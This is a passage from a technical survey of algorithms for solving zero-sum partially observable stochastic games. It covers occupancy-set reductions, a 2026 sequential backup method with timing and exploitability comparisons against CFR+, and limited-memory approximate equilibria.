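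Their own reduction gives each player an occupancy set, which contains every occupancy state that could result from that player's prescriptions so far, whatever the opponent has done. A player can track this set without knowing the opponent's strategy. The true occupancy state is the only one that belongs to both players' sets. Each player then chooses prescriptions to maximise their worst outcome across the states in their set.

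The player's past prescriptions determine the set, so tracking it does not in itself make planning easier. The practical benefit is that finite collections of linear functions can represent the value function. This makes it possible to use a form of PBVI with a bound on exploitability, the amount by which a strategy's worst-case reward falls short of the game's value.

They tested three variants on eight small games with a two-hour limit. On a five-step adversarial tiger problem, the best variant had an exploitability of 0.00, compared with 0.03 for CFR+, a faster form of CFR, while an HSVI method ran out of time. The results were less reliable on pursuit games. In one with four steps, the variants had exploitabilities of 37, 48 and 1.

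Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye (2026), in *An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs*, made the backup faster by choosing the first player's prescription and then the second's, instead of solving for both at once. This ordering exists only in the calculation, and the players still move simultaneously. A backup takes time polynomial in the number of private histories and stored vectors, but the number of histories still grows exponentially with the horizon. The table gives computing times, with exploitability in brackets.

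| Game | Steps | 2025 method | 2026 method | CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial tiger | 5 | 51 s (0.00) | 30 s (0.00) | 181 s (0.01) |
| Adversarial tiger | 10 | 7,648 s (0.05) | 287 s (0.02) | Out of memory |
| Recycling robots | 3 | 5 s (0.00) | 27 s (0.00) | 6 s (0.00) |
| Recycling robots | 7 | 1,969 s (0.02) | 84 s (0.01) | Out of memory |
| Competitive tiger | 7 | 1,685 s (0.06) | 450 s (0.08) | Out of memory |

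The new method is up to 26.6 times as fast on long problems but slower on some short ones. Its strategies for the competitive tiger problem are also slightly more exploitable. All these games are far smaller than Stratego.

### Keeping only recent information

With an infinite horizon, the common and private records grow forever. Sang and Maheshwari let players use only the last $\ell$ additions to each record, which leaves a game with finitely many states and prescriptions. They prove that an equilibrium of this limited-memory game is an approximate equilibrium of the original if old information loses its influence quickly enough.

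Their results are theoretical, with a worked example instead of experiments. In the example, all players see the same noisy signal of a hidden state, and their private information is redrawn at every step. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, no player can gain more than

$$\frac{10\,\alpha^{\ell}}{(1-\gamma_d)^2}$$

by changing strategy, where $\alpha<1$ measures how slowly the past fades. With $\alpha=0.5$ and a discount factor of 0.95, a window of 12 steps is needed to bring this below 1. If each addition to the common record can take four values, there are about 17 million such windows.

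The example needs a state that changes quickly. In a two-state problem with signals that are right 85% of the time, the current state must shift the probabilities of the next one by less than 0.18. A tiger that stays put while the players listen far exceeds this limit. The assumption that beliefs do not depend on strategies also rules out poker, where what a bet reveals about a player's cards depends on how that player bets with each hand.
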